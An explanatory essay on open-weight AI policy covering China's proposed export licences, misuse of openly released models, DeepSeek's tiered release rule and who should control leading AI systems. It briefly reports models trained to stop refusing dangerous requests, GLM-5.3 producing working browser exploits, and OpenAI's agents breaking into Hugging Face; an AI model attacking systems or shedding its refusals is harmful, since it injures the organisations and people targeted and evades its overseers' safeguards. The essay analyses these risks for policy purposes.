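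In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of leading models, including the weights. The draft covers models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least two trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten. It exempts technology that is already public, which, as ChinaTalk points out, gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rule takes effect. As of October 2026, no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but four had reached the size threshold. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the controls would not cover access through websites and apps. Foreigners could therefore still use a covered model, but its developer would need a licence to give them the weights.

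Beijing may not intend to go that far. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech both encouraged open source and demanded "security and controllability", and concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply but is not actually doing so. Some companies have already held back weights. Alibaba published its newest flagship model without them in November, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

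Western suppliers have their own reasons to publish models or keep them closed. Meta became the best-known American publisher of open weights with its Llama models, but it offered Muse Spark, its flagship of April 2026, only as a service. The French company Mistral publishes many models and earns money from hosting and adapting them, but it has kept others closed. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and has the most durable motive of the three, since every new user of an open model is a possible customer for its chips. Open models therefore also add to the income of the company that already profits most from AI.

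Public money could reduce this dependence. If a consortium of countries paid for one strong open model a year, it could release the model without Beijing's permission or a business reason. Training a model for a few hundred million dollars would cost far less than funding a laboratory that aimed to lead, and Kimi K2.5 suggests that such a model could be good.

### Models that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that criminals get them too. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. AISI warns that all of this becomes impossible once the weights are out, and users can often train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software for attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

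Hackers already misuse openly released AI models. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Openly released models can also help find ways to attack software. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's open code before the update reaches users. When Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study such fixes, the model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

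Defenders of openness reply that the same tools help the victims. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The attackers were closed models run by their own developer, so keeping weights secret does not guarantee safety either. Other researchers ask how much an open model adds to what criminals could already do with a search engine or an older model. By that test, publishing a model no stronger than those already public does little harm.

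The reply is fairly strong for hacking, where defenders can find and fix a flaw before an attacker uses it, and where the lag of several months gives the makers of important software a head start with closed models. It is weaker for organisations that are slow to fix flaws. The Next Web quotes the critic Papadatos, who says a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The reply is weakest for biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a pathogen and a vaccine takes months at best. A sensible rule on openness would therefore depend on the danger, since a model might be safe to publish in one respect and not in another.

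### Between open and closed

DeepSeek adopted a rule of this kind on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; open release of its strongest models faces stricter review") that the company will test each model for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will run the tests without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters are not part of the released weights.

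- **Weaker than the best open model:** DeepSeek may publish the weights after ordinary safety tests.
- **Equal to the best open model but behind the best closed ones:** the company must do extra analysis, and an internal committee must approve.
- **Equal to the best closed models:** DeepSeek may publish only if its tests show a wide safety margin.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) ("Chinese AI may block downloads of its most advanced technologies") adds that approval for the online service does not count as approval for a download, and that DeepSeek has not closed any particular model. The policy has a gap because its benchmark rises with each stronger open release. Once a rival publishes a stronger open model, DeepSeek may release anything weaker after ordinary tests, even if the committee would have had to approve the same release a month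 earlier. The committee consists of at least seven people from within the company, so a few employees of a private firm decide which abilities the rest of the world can download.

Staged release lets a developer decide gradually how much to publish. In 2019 OpenAI published a small version of its GPT-2 model, then published the largest nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave others time to prepare, but OpenAI could not take back any version it had published. Governments could also require developers to publish model weights after a fixed period, much as patents expire. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so it would lose few sales by publishing them after two years. The rule would need exceptions for models with dangerous abilities, and rivals could learn something from the old designs.

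Giving the public access to closed models avoids the danger of releasing a model that can't be recalled. A government can buy subscriptions for its citizens, as Estonia arranged for about 20,000 secondary-school students in 2025. A $20 monthly subscription for all 342 million Americans would cost $82 billion a year at full price. Sam Altman has suggested a "universal basic compute" that would give everyone a share of a powerful model's capacity to use, sell or donate, which would spread income as well as access. Neither approach would spread much control, because the company would still decide what its model refuses to do and could change the model at any time.

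### From a few owners to a few officials

Nationalisation and a joint laboratory give officials power over AI, and officials may be no more trustworthy than founders. In nonplus's estimates, most of the risk of extreme concentration of power came from heads of government. The police and the courts can act against a company that abuses its AI, but a government that owns the AI also commands the police. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in 2024 that merging the leading Western laboratories into a single project would probably be a mistake because it would concentrate power, whereas several rival projects can check one another.

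Even small public projects raise the question of who controls them. California's Secretary of Government Operations would appoint eight of the 14 people designing CalCompute, and legislative leaders would appoint the other six. That hardly matters for a university computer, but it would matter a great deal if the same structure governed a superintelligence.

Supporters of public control can answer that voters can remove officials but not Mark Zuckerberg. Public bodies also have to explain themselves to courts and journalists, although a secret military project would escape much of that. Control could also be divided, with one body owning the computers, another setting the rules for the model and a third auditing both. This answer is sound where courts and elections work, but it offers little to people in an autocracy.

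Open weights keep control out of a few hands better than any other proposal, because nobody can control all the copies, but they only protect against concentrated control if the copies are good enough to matter.

### If one system were far ahead

An open model helps a patient who wants a diagnosis or a pupil who wants a tutor just as much when somebody else has a better one. But in lawsuits, financial markets, elections and cyberattacks, it is less useful against an opponent with a better model. Similarly, a chess program from 2010 can still beat any human, but it rarely wins a game against a current one.

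If one company's system pulled years ahead of the rest, open weights and public models would still give people a decent minimum that no owner could take away, which would help keep them from poverty and dependence. But they would do little to limit the leader's power, and public computing on today's scale could not close the gap.

Only proposals that apply to the leading system itself would still affect who holds control. A duty to serve customers on equal terms would stop its owner from keeping it for private use. Binding rules on the system's behaviour, set by a legislature or a citizens' jury, could forbid it to favour its owner. Nationalisation would take it out of private hands but might give it to one leader. All three depend on a state that can still enforce its laws against the company, so they would have to be in force before AI made it easy to seize power. A joint laboratory would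 matter only if it had built the leading system or its members had secured a right to a copy. Countries have the most reason to agree to such an arrangement while none of them knows who will lead.

Public computing would also help enforce a law against secret favouritism or hoarding. Such a law needs inspectors who can test a powerful model and understand the result, and achieving NSF's modest aim of staying within reach of the leaders would help train them. If a government's experts had never worked with a system close to the best, the government would have to rely on the company's own account of what its AI was doing.
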